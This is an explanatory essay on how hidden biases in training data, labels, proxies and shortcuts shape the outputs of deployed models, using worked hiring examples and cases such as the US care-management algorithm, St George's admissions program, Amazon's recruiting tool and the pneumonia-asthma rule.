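# Hidden biases in real-world data: how they shape AI outputs and how organisations can find and correct them

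## How a deployed model comes to hold patterns nobody chose

A machine-learning model is a formula that turns facts about a case into a prediction, and a computer sets the numbers in the formula by working through past cases. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, hospitals to flag patients who may soon get worse, and employers to rank CVs. A model has a hidden bias when it has picked up a pattern from those past cases that works against a group of people, and that nobody put there on purpose or knows about. The worry is older than the current wave of AI, but the debate took its present shape in 2016. That year, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts, the news site ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a tool that US courts consult about a defendant's risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were far more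 likely than white defendants to have a high-risk score, although race was not among the tool's inputs.

Usually one organisation, the provider, builds and supplies a model, and another, the deployer, runs it on its own applicants, patients, clients or citizens. This split is much of the reason patterns go unnoticed. The patterns themselves come from fitting the model, which is simple enough to follow by hand.

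The developer starts with a table of past cases. Each row is one example, such as a job applicant. Most columns hold features, which are facts that the organisation will also have about the next applicant. One column holds the label, the recorded outcome that the model has to predict, such as "hired" or "cost of care". The developer then picks a type of formula with adjustable numbers and runs a fitting procedure. The procedure compares the formula's predictions with the labels, adds up the errors, shifts the numbers a little in whichever direction makes the total smaller, and repeats this until the total stops falling. The same procedure applies to a credit score, which may have a dozen adjustable numbers, and to a large neural network, which may have many billions.

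That rule applies regardless of why a feature correlates with the label. A feature can lower the error because it causes the outcome, because of a quirk in the record-keeping, or because the people who produced the labels acted often enough on an old prejudice. Any pattern the model ends up using is a learned regularity. Fazelpour and Danks (2021) write in *Algorithmic bias* that practically every learning algorithm produces a model that partly mirrors the statistics of its historical data.

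### A hiring file with two features

A hypothetical firm hires call-centre staff and has kept records on 1,000 past applicants. Each record has two features, the applicant's typing test result and whether their CV shows an employment gap of a year or more. The label is whether the applicant was hired.

| Typing test | Gap in employment | Applicants | Hired | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | No | 400 | 240 | 60% |
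| Passed | Yes | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Failed | No | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Failed | Yes | 100 | 5 | 5% |

Without any features, the formula does best by giving every applicant the same score, 34.5%, which is the share of applicants the firm hired. The error, measured as the average squared distance between score and outcome (1 for hired, 0 for rejected), is then 0.226. If the formula can use the typing test, it gives 52% to applicants who passed and 17% to those who failed, and the error drops to 0.195. If it can also use the employment gap, it gives applicants in each row of the table a score equal to the share hired in that row, and the error drops to 0.181. The procedure keeps the employment gap because dropping it would raise the error.

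A model can learn to penalise gaps in CVs without anyone writing a rule against them. Suppose a recruiter, now long retired, set aside CVs with gaps when applications piled up, perhaps without noticing. Her habit is recorded in the training labels, so the model now applies it to every new application, even when there are few to review.

The file has no column for sex either. Suppose that women made up 150 of the 200 applicants with a gap and 350 of the 800 without one, and that men and women passed the typing test at the same rate, whether or not they had a gap. The firm invites everyone who scores above 50%, which means everyone in the top row. It therefore invites 225 of the 500 men (45%) and 175 of the 500 women (35%). Using the typing test alone, it would have invited half of the men and half of the women.

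The employment gap has become a proxy, a permitted variable that carries information about a protected attribute. The law restricts unequal treatment based on protected attributes, such as race, sex, age or disability. Here the proxy is a single column that anyone looking at the table can spot. A commercial model may use hundreds of features, and a combination of them can carry the same information even when no single column looks suspicious.

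The label needs as much scrutiny as the features, because "hired" records what the firm decided, not who would have done the job well. Of the 100 applicants who passed the test and had a gap, the firm turned away 80, so it has no record of how those 80 would have performed. Fazelpour and Danks discuss this as the selective labels problem: past decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. Even if the recruiter's habit were entirely mistaken, the file would contain no evidence against it.

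Some of the patterns a model learns are shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist at MIT, told the computing magazine Communications of the ACM that medical images showing tuberculosis often come from poorer countries with older imaging machines, which leave a digital signature that models learn to associate with the disease. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts by their behaviour, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions such as real use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some face-analysis tools trained on pictures of celebrities had learned to treat make-up as a sign of female sex, which worked less well on women who were not famous.

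### Three routes into a deployed system

Where a pattern got in largely decides who has a chance of finding it.

Providers often train one model on data pooled from many sources and sell it to every customer. Buying in a model is common in medicine. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80% of US hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 got at least some of it from the company that supplies their electronic health records. Pooling dilutes the quirks of any one site, so the retired recruiter would be only one influence among hundreds. But it doesn't dilute a pattern that most sites share, and the model carries that pattern to all the customers at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even lenders who buy different products can all end up refusing the same person, if the products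 learned from the same dataset and it contained an anomaly.

Other models learn from the records of a single organisation. A provider may build a separate model for each customer, as the hiring-test company pymetrics did, or fine-tune a general one by continuing its training on the customer's data. Some deployers build their own models. UC Davis Health, a Californian hospital system, used its health records and insurance claims to build a model that predicts which patients will end up in hospital or an emergency department within a year, according to *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*. Models trained in these ways pick up local regularities, which are patterns that hold at one site, employer or period but may not hold elsewhere. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that is trained only in Pittsburgh but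 meant for the whole United States. The car may learn Pittsburgh's driving customs along with the rules of the road, and its driving would still be right for Pittsburgh.

The newest route involves no hiring file. A provider trains a general language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, then tunes it on judgements of its answers. The deployer writes a prompt asking the model to rate a CV for a post. The patterns that shape the rating come from how people have written about jobs, names, schools and towns, and from the tuning. Margaret Mitchell, who used to lead Google's Ethical AI research group, told Communications of the ACM that systems can learn sexism and racism simply by "soaking up data from the world". The prompt can also add patterns. If the invented firm pastes in five CVs of recent successful hires as a guide, none is likely to have a gap, and the model may reproduce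 the recruiter's habit without any further training.

In practice, these routes combine. A CV-screening product can be a general model that a software vendor has fine-tuned on several employers' decisions and that another employer then steers with a prompt. Choices made early in this chain affect the final product, so the organisation deploying it can be affected by decisions it never knew about. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) shows, with formal results and experiments, that when an upstream model satisfies certain fairness conditions, the trade-off between performance and fairness changes for the models built on it, even if the downstream developer is using a different notion of fairness.

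### What the provider and the deployer cannot see

If the call-centre firm sends its file to a provider, the provider can inspect every row and every number in the model, and will find that gaps count against applicants. But it can't know about the recruiter, so the pattern looks like a reasonable preference for steady workers. The provider also won't learn what happens later, because records of who did well in the job, or which patients recovered, stay in the deployer's systems unless somebody arranges to send them back. And if the firm never recorded sex, or removed it for privacy before sending the file, the provider can't make the comparison by sex that gave 45% against 35%.

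Somebody in the firm may remember the recruiter, but a deployer that buys in a model usually has neither the training data nor access to the internals. Danks and London note that developers often do not disclose exactly which data they used, so a user who sees only the finished model may not know of any problems with the data. *AI Supply Chains* finds that explanations become less faithful as the chain of organisations gets longer and wider, which limits how much asking for one helps. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) likewise describes chains in which information is unevenly spread and there is little documentation of who depends on whom. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, had to extract even an outline of these links by machine from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other public documents, and their map still lacks private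 deals.

Skill and attention also matter. Chang and colleagues used a survey sent to the person who knew most about each hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. Of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 57% said they evaluated all or most of their models for bias, 17% said they evaluated some or a few, and 21% did not know whether they did. About half of the hospitals approached replied, and it is hard to tell from a "yes" how thorough the evaluation was, so the true picture could well be worse.

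The staff who use a model every day are badly placed to make up for this. The Epic Sepsis Model, a vendor's tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was in use at hundreds of US hospitals before any independent evaluation. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, attributes the delay to clinicians seeing alerts one patient at a time, which leaves them unable to judge performance across a population. A recruiter who reads one score at a time is in the same position, because a low score for an applicant with a gap in the CV doesn't look odd on its own.

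Counting hits and misses could expose the sepsis model's failure, but the hiring model would pass that test. Developers normally test a model on records they held back from training, and the invented firm's held-back records come from the same years and the same recruiter. If "above 50%" counts as a prediction of "hired", the typing test alone predicts 67.5% of past decisions correctly, and adding the employment gap raises that to 73.5%. Reproducing the recruiter's habit therefore increases measured accuracy, so removing the employment gap appears to make the model worse.

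Testing a model on data from another source can expose a shortcut. The tuberculosis model, for example, would perform worse in a hospital that scans sick and healthy patients on the same machine. Such testing is much less effective at exposing a widespread pattern. If most employers mark down career gaps, the hiring model will also predict the next employer's decisions well. Switching to a rival product may not help either because, according to Communications of the ACM, any good machine-learning system will find the same regularities in the same data.

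### Senses of "bias"

"Biased" has several meanings, so whether the hypothetical hiring model is biased depends on which one the speaker intends. People in this field often misunderstand each other because they use the word differently.

In the descriptive sense, a bias is any systematic lean, whether or not it is harmful. The difference between 45% and 35% is a bias in this sense, and so is the model's preference for people who can type, which the firm wanted. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) gives the example of a die weighted to land on six. A gambler who uses the die secretly cheats the other players, but the same die harms no one in a classroom where the teacher has promised the whole class a better grade for rolling sixes by any means.

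Statistical bias is systematic error. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a publication of the US standards agency NIST, contrast it with random error, which balances out on average. Whether a model has statistical bias depends on what its scores are compared with. The invented model has none when compared with the label "hired", because it gives a score of 20% to a group of whom the firm hired 20%. Its scores may still be badly wrong about who can do the job, and nobody can tell, because the label never measured that.

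Most people use "bias" in the moral sense, to mean an unfair disadvantage. Danks and London stress that the same thing can be biased by one standard and not by another. When they wrote, women made up 7.8% of US aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures differ from women's share of the population, but whether either is a moral bias depends on the moral standard applied and on how the numbers came about. Fazelpour and Danks note that the same student-support algorithm could be unbiased at one university and biased at another.

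Emory and Grossman hold that discriminatory bias is always statistical bias too. That seems too strong, at least if statistical bias is measured against the recorded data, because a model can reproduce those records without systematic error and still pass on a disadvantage they contain.

From here on, "bias" on its own has the moral sense, "statistical bias" means systematic error against a stated standard, and "difference" means only that groups differ. One exception is "unverbalized bias", a term from research on language models for a factor that shifts a model's decisions but does not appear in its written reasoning. Here "bias" is only descriptive, because such a factor may turn out to be harmless. "Accurate data" correctly record what they are supposed to record. "Unbiased data" can guide the decision at hand without carrying an unfair disadvantage into it, so calling data unbiased is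 a moral judgement as well as a statistical one.

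## Telling inaccurate data from accurate data about an unequal world

Accurate data can reflect an unfair disadvantage, so correcting errors in the data may not remove a suspect pattern. An organisation that finds one first has to work out what kind of problem it has, and four questions are enough to do this in most cases. It makes sense to check for clerical errors first, because they can look like any of the deeper problems and are the easiest to rule out. The examples come from the hypothetical call-centre firm, which has now noticed that its model gives lower scores to applicants with employment gaps.

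1. Is the record wrong? The software that reads CVs may count two years of study abroad as a gap. Staff can compare a few hundred entries with the original CVs. They should count the errors for men and women separately, since an error rate that looks low overall may fall mostly on one group.
2. Is the sample unrepresentative? Every entry can be right while the file leaves people out. If the firm used to advertise only to students, it has hardly seen anyone returning from years of caring for a relative, and the few it did see may be unusual.
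3. Does the label stand in badly for what the firm cares about? The firm wants people who handle calls well and stay, but its label is "hired".
4. Is everything correct, and the recorded world unjust? People with gaps may really leave the job sooner, because the nurseries near the call centre open after the early shift starts.

A single file can have several of these faults at once.

Correcting entries fixes wrong records, and collecting the missing cases fixes an unrepresentative sample, but neither fixes a bad label. In the invented file, the firm hired 20 of the 100 applicants who had passed the typing test and had a gap, so the model's estimate of 20% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 percentage points. With 10,000 such applicants, the margin would shrink to less than 1 point, and the model would reproduce the recruiter's habit ten times more precisely. The firm needs to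 record something else, so somebody has to decide what to measure. If people with gaps leave more often because of nursery hours, even a perfect record of who stays will count against them. A later shift might change that, but measuring the applicants better won't.

### A health algorithm with the wrong label

The best-documented case of a bad label comes from US health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers had access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the label it was trained to predict and the patients' later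 health, which outsiders rarely get. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, all of them insured, at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. If a patient scored above the 55th, the hospital asked their doctor to consider the programme for them.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's costs the following year. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Laboratory results and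 blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at the same score.

Both findings hold because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Drawing on earlier research, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest likely reasons, including difficulties with transport, jobs and childcare that make it harder to see a doctor, lower trust in medicine, and the way doctors perceive Black patients. Whatever the reasons, a Black patient had to be sicker than a White one to reach the same predicted cost. The bills were accurate and the sample covered the hospital's own patients. The label was at fault because unequal access to care made cost a poor measure of illness.

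According to the study's abstract, remedying the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7 to 46.5%. These percentages are the share of automatically selected patients who are Black, not the share of Black patients who are selected. The 46.5%, the study's best-known figure, comes from a simulation. The researchers took a White patient above the 97th-percentile line and a Black patient below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Because the simulation used race and recorded illness directly, 46.5% measures how large the gap was, not what a trained model achieved.

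In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label each model had to predict. They used the same training procedure for all three and excluded race. They then looked at the 3% of held-out patients with the highest scores under each model.

| Label | Black patients among the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
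|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share, from 14.1% to 26.7%, still far short of the 46.5% from the swap. This is presumably in part because a model has to forecast illness from last year's claims, while the swap used illness that doctors had already recorded. Later accounts often confuse the two results. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes the rise to 46.5% to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, and *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* makes much the same mistake. A hospital relying on either account would expect too much from changing its label.

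The manufacturer found the same pattern outside the original hospital when it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A trial label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors made the final decision on who entered the programme, but they did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each score band would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have made it 26.9%.

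The case also shows how an ordinary check can miss a bad label. This algorithm would have passed a test of whether equal scores go with equal costs, but failed one that compared scores with health. Ragnedda and Ruiu describe the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They have the figure wrong, but they are right in their main argument that an audit that starts after the organisation has chosen the target may certify an unequal policy. They want auditors to record who chose the target, which alternatives that person considered, and why the chosen measure represents the goal.

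### Faithful records of past choices

Unlike cost, many labels measure only the organisation's own opinion. *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), describes a computer program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to screen applicants in the 1980s. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote it to save work and make selection more consistent. Franglen studied how the staff graded applications and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's. By 1982 the program was doing all of the initial selection.

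The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. It then gave women and people from ethnic minorities a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. Two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, reported it to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986, and the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

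Franglen wrote the rules by hand rather than using machine learning, but like a fitting procedure, he changed the formula until it matched past decisions. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no bias and only passed on what the school's selection already contained. The high correlation measured how closely the program copied the panel, though it must have looked like proof of quality. Checking the panel's gradings for clerical errors would have found nothing, because they accurately recorded the panel's choices. But they were a poor measure of who would make a good doctor, and asking what the label stood in for would have exposed that problem.

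St George's also had a better record than most London medical schools. Of its students, 12% had names that sounded non-European, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. The editorial presented this as more worrying than reassuring, since other schools may have been making similar choices without a program that anyone could inspect.

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is often cited alongside St George's, but it is harder to classify. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five people familiar with the project. From 2014 Amazon built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The CVs covered ten years and came mostly from men. By 2015 the company realised that the system was not rating candidates for technical posts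 in a gender-neutral way. It penalised CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the models neutral to the particular terms but could not be sure that other terms would not produce similar bias. It had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

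Dastin does not say what label the models were trained to predict, so the usual account, that the tool copied a male-dominated industry, is an inference, though it may be right. If the models learned from whom Amazon had hired, they may have absorbed recruiters' preferences, as the program at St George's did. If they learned only what past candidates' CVs looked like, the problem was closer to an unrepresentative sample, in which words that women use were rare. Adding more CVs from women would help correct the sample but would do little about recruiters' preferences. Dastin's sources also described problems with the underlying data and results that were almost random, so the tool may also have been inaccurate.

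### The quality and its measurement

At St George's and in the health algorithm, people treated a measurement as if it were the thing they wanted to know. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, describe the gap between the two mathematically. Their "construct space" contains the qualities a decision-maker would use if they could be observed, such as how well an applicant knows the job. Their "observed space" contains what the decision-maker can record, such as years of experience. Any real decision rule has to start from the observed space. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) presents the framework with the same split for outcomes, which include the labels in a dataset. For example, creditworthiness is a construct, and loan default is its recorded stand-in. In the health algorithm, illness was the construct and cost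 was the stand-in.

A measurement can be biased by distorting the differences between groups more than the differences within them. Suppose two men type at 40 and 60 words a minute, and so do two women. The firm's test uses a keyboard built for large hands and records the men at 40 and 60 but the women at 30 and 50. The test preserves the 20-word difference within each sex but creates a 10-word difference between men and women who type at the same speed. Friedler and colleagues call this structural bias, and they measure it by dividing the distortion between groups by the average distortion within them. A test that is merely noisy for everybody therefore gets a low value.

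The firm sees only the recorded speeds, so it has to assume something about the real ones. One assumption, which Friedler and colleagues call "what you see is what you get", is that recorded differences between people are close to the true ones. If so, the women type 10 words a minute slower. The competing assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have almost the same distribution of true speeds. If so, the test understates every woman's speed by 10 words a minute. The four recorded speeds fit both assumptions equally well.

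The choice between these two views determines which decisions are fair. If the records match reality, the fair rule treats people with similar scores similarly, and a rule that equalises the two groups' results is unfair to the faster typists. If the groups are equal and the test is skewed, the equalising rule avoids discrimination, while treating similar scores similarly reproduces the skew in the decision. Friedler and colleagues conclude that neither rule works under both views. They also prove that, even when the records are accurate, any yes-or-no decision gives different outcomes to some pair of almost identical people.

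Evidence can do more to settle the choice than they suggest, since they present it largely as a matter of the designer's beliefs about the task. A second measurement with different weaknesses can often narrow the choice, as laboratory results did for the health algorithm, and the firm could repeat its test on another keyboard. The truth may also lie between the two assumptions, since a skewed test can exaggerate a real difference. In that case, requiring equal results from the groups is unfair to the stronger one.

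But "we're all equal" has another reading that measurement can't settle. Friedler and colleagues acknowledge that someone may accept that the groups differ and still want to treat them as equal, because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. A college that selects on ability at the time of application and one that selects on potential at birth can disagree about what to do with identical records, because they disagree about what people should be held responsible for.

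### Acting on accurate generalisations

Suppose the firm has fixed everything it can. It hired every applicant in a batch of 400 who had passed the typing test, regardless of their CVs, and a year later it recorded who was still there. Of the 300 without a gap in their CVs, 60 had left (20%). Of the 100 with a gap, 35 had left (35%). The records are right, nobody is missing, and the label measures what the firm cares about. Most of the people with gaps are women. A new applicant, Dana, has a two-year gap that began when her last employer unlawfully dismissed her for being pregnant. Leaving the firm's legal duties aside, may it turn her down because 35% of the people with gaps left?

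There is a serious case for letting the firm use the gaps in hiring. Nobody can hire without generalising, and even the typing test relies on a generalisation about people who type at a certain speed. The statistic also has some value, because the firm can expect about 24 departures per 100 hires if it hires from the whole pool and 20 if it hires only people without gaps. Those four extra departures burden others, including the colleagues who cover the shifts and perhaps an applicant who would have stayed. A published rule applied to everyone may also be fairer than a recruiter's mood, and if the firm hides the gaps, recruiters may guess at reliability from an accent or an address. A stronger argument, from "what you see is what you get", is that ignoring sound records to even out the groups wrongs people.

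The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman offers a reply that accepts the statistic as accurate. She argues that people have a duty not to compound injustice, so they have a reason not to use the effects of an earlier wrong as grounds for making its victim worse off. This fits Dana's case well. The firm did not dismiss her, but if it rejected her over the resulting gap, the dismissal would lead to a second lost job. The argument is weaker for an applicant who spent the gap travelling, and the firm's yes-or-no column does not distinguish the two. The duty can also be outweighed. A hospital should not employ an untrained surgeon even if an unjust school system explains the lack of training. Here, though, the duty looks strong enough to outweigh four departures per 100 hires.

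Dana might object that the firm should judge her as an individual. Any forecast about her has to draw on what other people did, but she can fairly ask the firm to use the relevant information about her that it can reasonably obtain. She may have spent six years in her previous call centre and have a reference to prove it, which is lost if the model's only input is whether she has a gap. The firm can meet this complaint by asking her. The complaint no longer applies if the firm has weighed everything and the gap still predicts departures. Some philosophers then appeal to autonomy, arguing that Dana can choose to act differently from the people she resembles. It is hard to see why that would rule out using the gap but not the typing test, unless the firm treats the forecast as settling what she will do.

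That last thought leads to moral encroachment, the view that the moral cost of a mistake affects how much evidence a person needs before believing something. *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* (Bolinger, 2020) begins with a real event. John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club the night before he was to receive the Presidential Medal of Freedom, when a woman handed him her coat-check ticket and ordered him to fetch her coat. All the other Black men in the club were uniformed attendants, so her assumption that he was one too was statistically likely. Some philosophers think the assumption was not irrational, and that the fault was in how she acted or in the belief being morally wrong. Others, including Rima Basu, hold that moral reasons against a belief can cancel the permission that the evidence would otherwise give.

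Bolinger also thinks the woman was irrational but explains it differently, by distinguishing being confident of something from accepting it. To accept something is to treat the question as closed, stop looking for evidence and plan as if it were true. High probability alone does not justify that. If an event sold 25 tickets and 500 people are in the stands, any one spectator is 95% likely to have got in without paying, yet it seems wrong to fine a particular man on that basis. For ordinary statistical evidence, she proposes comparing the best action given the actual odds with the best action given certainty. If they differ, the evidence is not good enough for acceptance. Harm to other people counts in this comparison, even if the person deciding doesn't care about it. She adds that generalisations about demographic groups concentrate the risk of mistakes on their members.

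If the firm were certain that Dana would leave within the year, it could reasonably reject her. With a 35% chance, it does better to interview her and ask about shifts. The firm is therefore entitled to be 35% confident that she will leave, but not to accept that she will. However, it can reply that it never believed Dana would leave, since it knows that 65% of people like her stay, and that it turned her down to save money. Moral encroachment hardly applies to that reply because it is a theory about belief. Hellman's argument applies better because it concerns the action. Moral encroachment becomes more relevant when the model's output reaches a recruiter as the words "high risk", because people readily take such a flag as a fact about the person.

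Bolinger's and Basu's accounts have both drawn a broader objection. *Why Are Some Statistical Generalizations Epistemically Risky?*, a master's thesis, argues that most versions of moral encroachment take the quality of the statistical evidence for granted and look for the fault in the moral facts around it. Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, looks at the statistical belief itself. She separates a statistic's accuracy from its projectability, which is whether a person may extend it to unobserved cases. Anyone who holds a statistical belief also makes an unspoken assumption about when the figure would stay true. That assumption can be wrong even when the figure is correct, and it then leads to errors in later reasoning. This flaw can affect any statistic, whether or not it concerns a sensitive group.

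The 35% figure is an example. The firm measured it when every shift began at six in the morning, before the nurseries opened. A recruiter who takes it to mean that people with gaps are unreliable will apply it to the new afternoon shift, where it may well be false. The editorial on St George's contains a real example of the same mistake. It conceded that some overseas doctors lacked the English to practise medicine, but it called excluding everyone with a foreign name an inefficient remedy and wanted better language tests if the existing examination for overseas doctors fell short. It also pointed out that everyone who had applied on the standard form would have had a good command of English. Even if the panel had been thinking of language, it would have applied a point about some overseas doctors to applicants with similar surnames.

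On Munton's argument, the firm can still use its figure for the early shift, but the firm looks responsible for that figure because it sets the hours. Munton (2023), in *Lost in (Modal) Space*, adds that keeping beliefs in proportion to the evidence may help people to know the world as it is while making it harder for them to learn how it could be. A manager who treats the 35% as a fact about applicants has little reason to try a later start. A manager who used the same figure to decide whom to offer a later start would be helping the people it describes, and Hellman's objection would no longer apply. In either case, the firm can't know which shifts the 35% holds for until it finds out why people left.

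## Deciding whether to rely on a correct pattern that nobody can explain

An organisation may have to decide whether to use a pattern when it can't find out why the pattern holds. The standard example comes from the mid-1990s, when a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which costs less and is safer for people who are not very ill. One of the methods produced rules that people could read, and one rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than those without.

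The rule was true of the records. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

The project's most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler formula. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher score than a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The team still chose logistic regression for use on patients. The network had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too, and the team knew ways to remove it. But they worried about other patterns it might have learned that nobody could see. If pregnant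 women also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk of death, and recommended sending pregnant women home.

### From a true prediction to a harmful rule

These invented death rates show how the harm would come about. A hospital treats 1,000 pneumonia patients, all as inpatients. The last column gives how many would have died if the hospital had sent them home, a number that no record contains.

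| Patients | Number | Deaths with usual hospital care | Deaths if sent home |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 100 | 5 (5%) | 25 (25%) |
| Without asthma | 900 | 99 (11%) | 126 (14%) |

A model fitted to these records gives patients with asthma a risk of 5% and everyone else 11%. Both figures are exactly right, and will also be right on records held back for testing. The hospital decides to send home anyone with a risk below 8%, so it sends home all 100 patients with asthma, and 25 of them die instead of 5. Sending home 100 of the other patients instead would have added 3 deaths.

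The model predicts what happens to patients under the care they normally get. The hospital needed to know how much difference admission makes, which is 20 percentage points for patients with asthma and 3 for the rest. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a conference talk, says people with asthma have less risk, "but only if we treat them quickly and aggressively". The prediction is harmless when a hospital uses it for something that doesn't change their care, such as estimating how many pneumonia patients will die next winter.

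Acting on the prediction also makes it false. If the hospital sent patients with asthma home, 25% of them would die, and a model retrained on that year's records would classify them as high-risk. The hospital would then admit them, their death rate would fall back to 5%, and the next model would classify them as low-risk, so the hospital would send them home again.

### The wrong question

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a dataset of 14,199 pneumonia patients and a newer kind of model. It adds up a separate risk curve for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect each one. The asthma effect appeared again. They proposed deleting the asthma curve, or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

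Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, think this repair does not address the underlying problem. The model was trained to predict a patient's chance of surviving with usual inpatient care, but its users wanted to know the chance of surviving at home. The researchers who built the original model in the 1990s had openly assumed that the two probabilities would be close for low-risk patients. For patients with asthma, they were far apart. Lasko and colleagues credit the readable model with revealing this, but they say the next step should have been to question the assumption rather than adjust the weight.

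The invented hospital example supports them. Without the asthma effect, the model gives all 1,000 patients the same risk, 10.4%. With a cut-off of 8%, nobody goes home, so the edit prevents the harm. But the true risk at home is 25% for patients with asthma and 14% for the others, so the estimate is still too low for both groups, and a hospital that chose a cut-off of 12% would send everyone home. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which makes the same deletion with an editing tool, calls it conservative because asthma arguably ought to raise the risk. Hospitals can't work out from their records how much to raise it if they admitted nearly everyone with asthma, and a trial that sent such patients home at random would be unethical.

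*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) describes the fault a little differently. In this account, the designers wanted to predict mortality "all other things being equal", but the recorded deaths also depended on how good and how prompt the treatment was. That is true, but it doesn't specify which treatment to hold constant. Lasko and colleagues' description is more useful to a hospital because it names the two options the hospital is choosing between.

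### Records of what doctors suspected

The asthma rule stood out because it contradicts what any doctor would expect. Health records contain many patterns that come from the care patients receive, and most are harder to notice. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients who visited two Boston hospitals within one year. They asked how well each of 272 common laboratory tests predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later.

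The researchers first ignored the test results and looked only at whether each test had been ordered. After they adjusted for age, sex and race, ordering the test was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, which included cholesterol tests from routine check-ups, patients who had the test were more likely to survive.

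Agniel and colleagues then compared how well each test's result and the timing of its order (the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's last test of the same kind) predicted survival. For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them (68%). For example, patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am were less likely to survive (85.4%) than patients with an abnormally low (93.0%) or abnormally high (91.4%) count at 4 pm. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about a patient.

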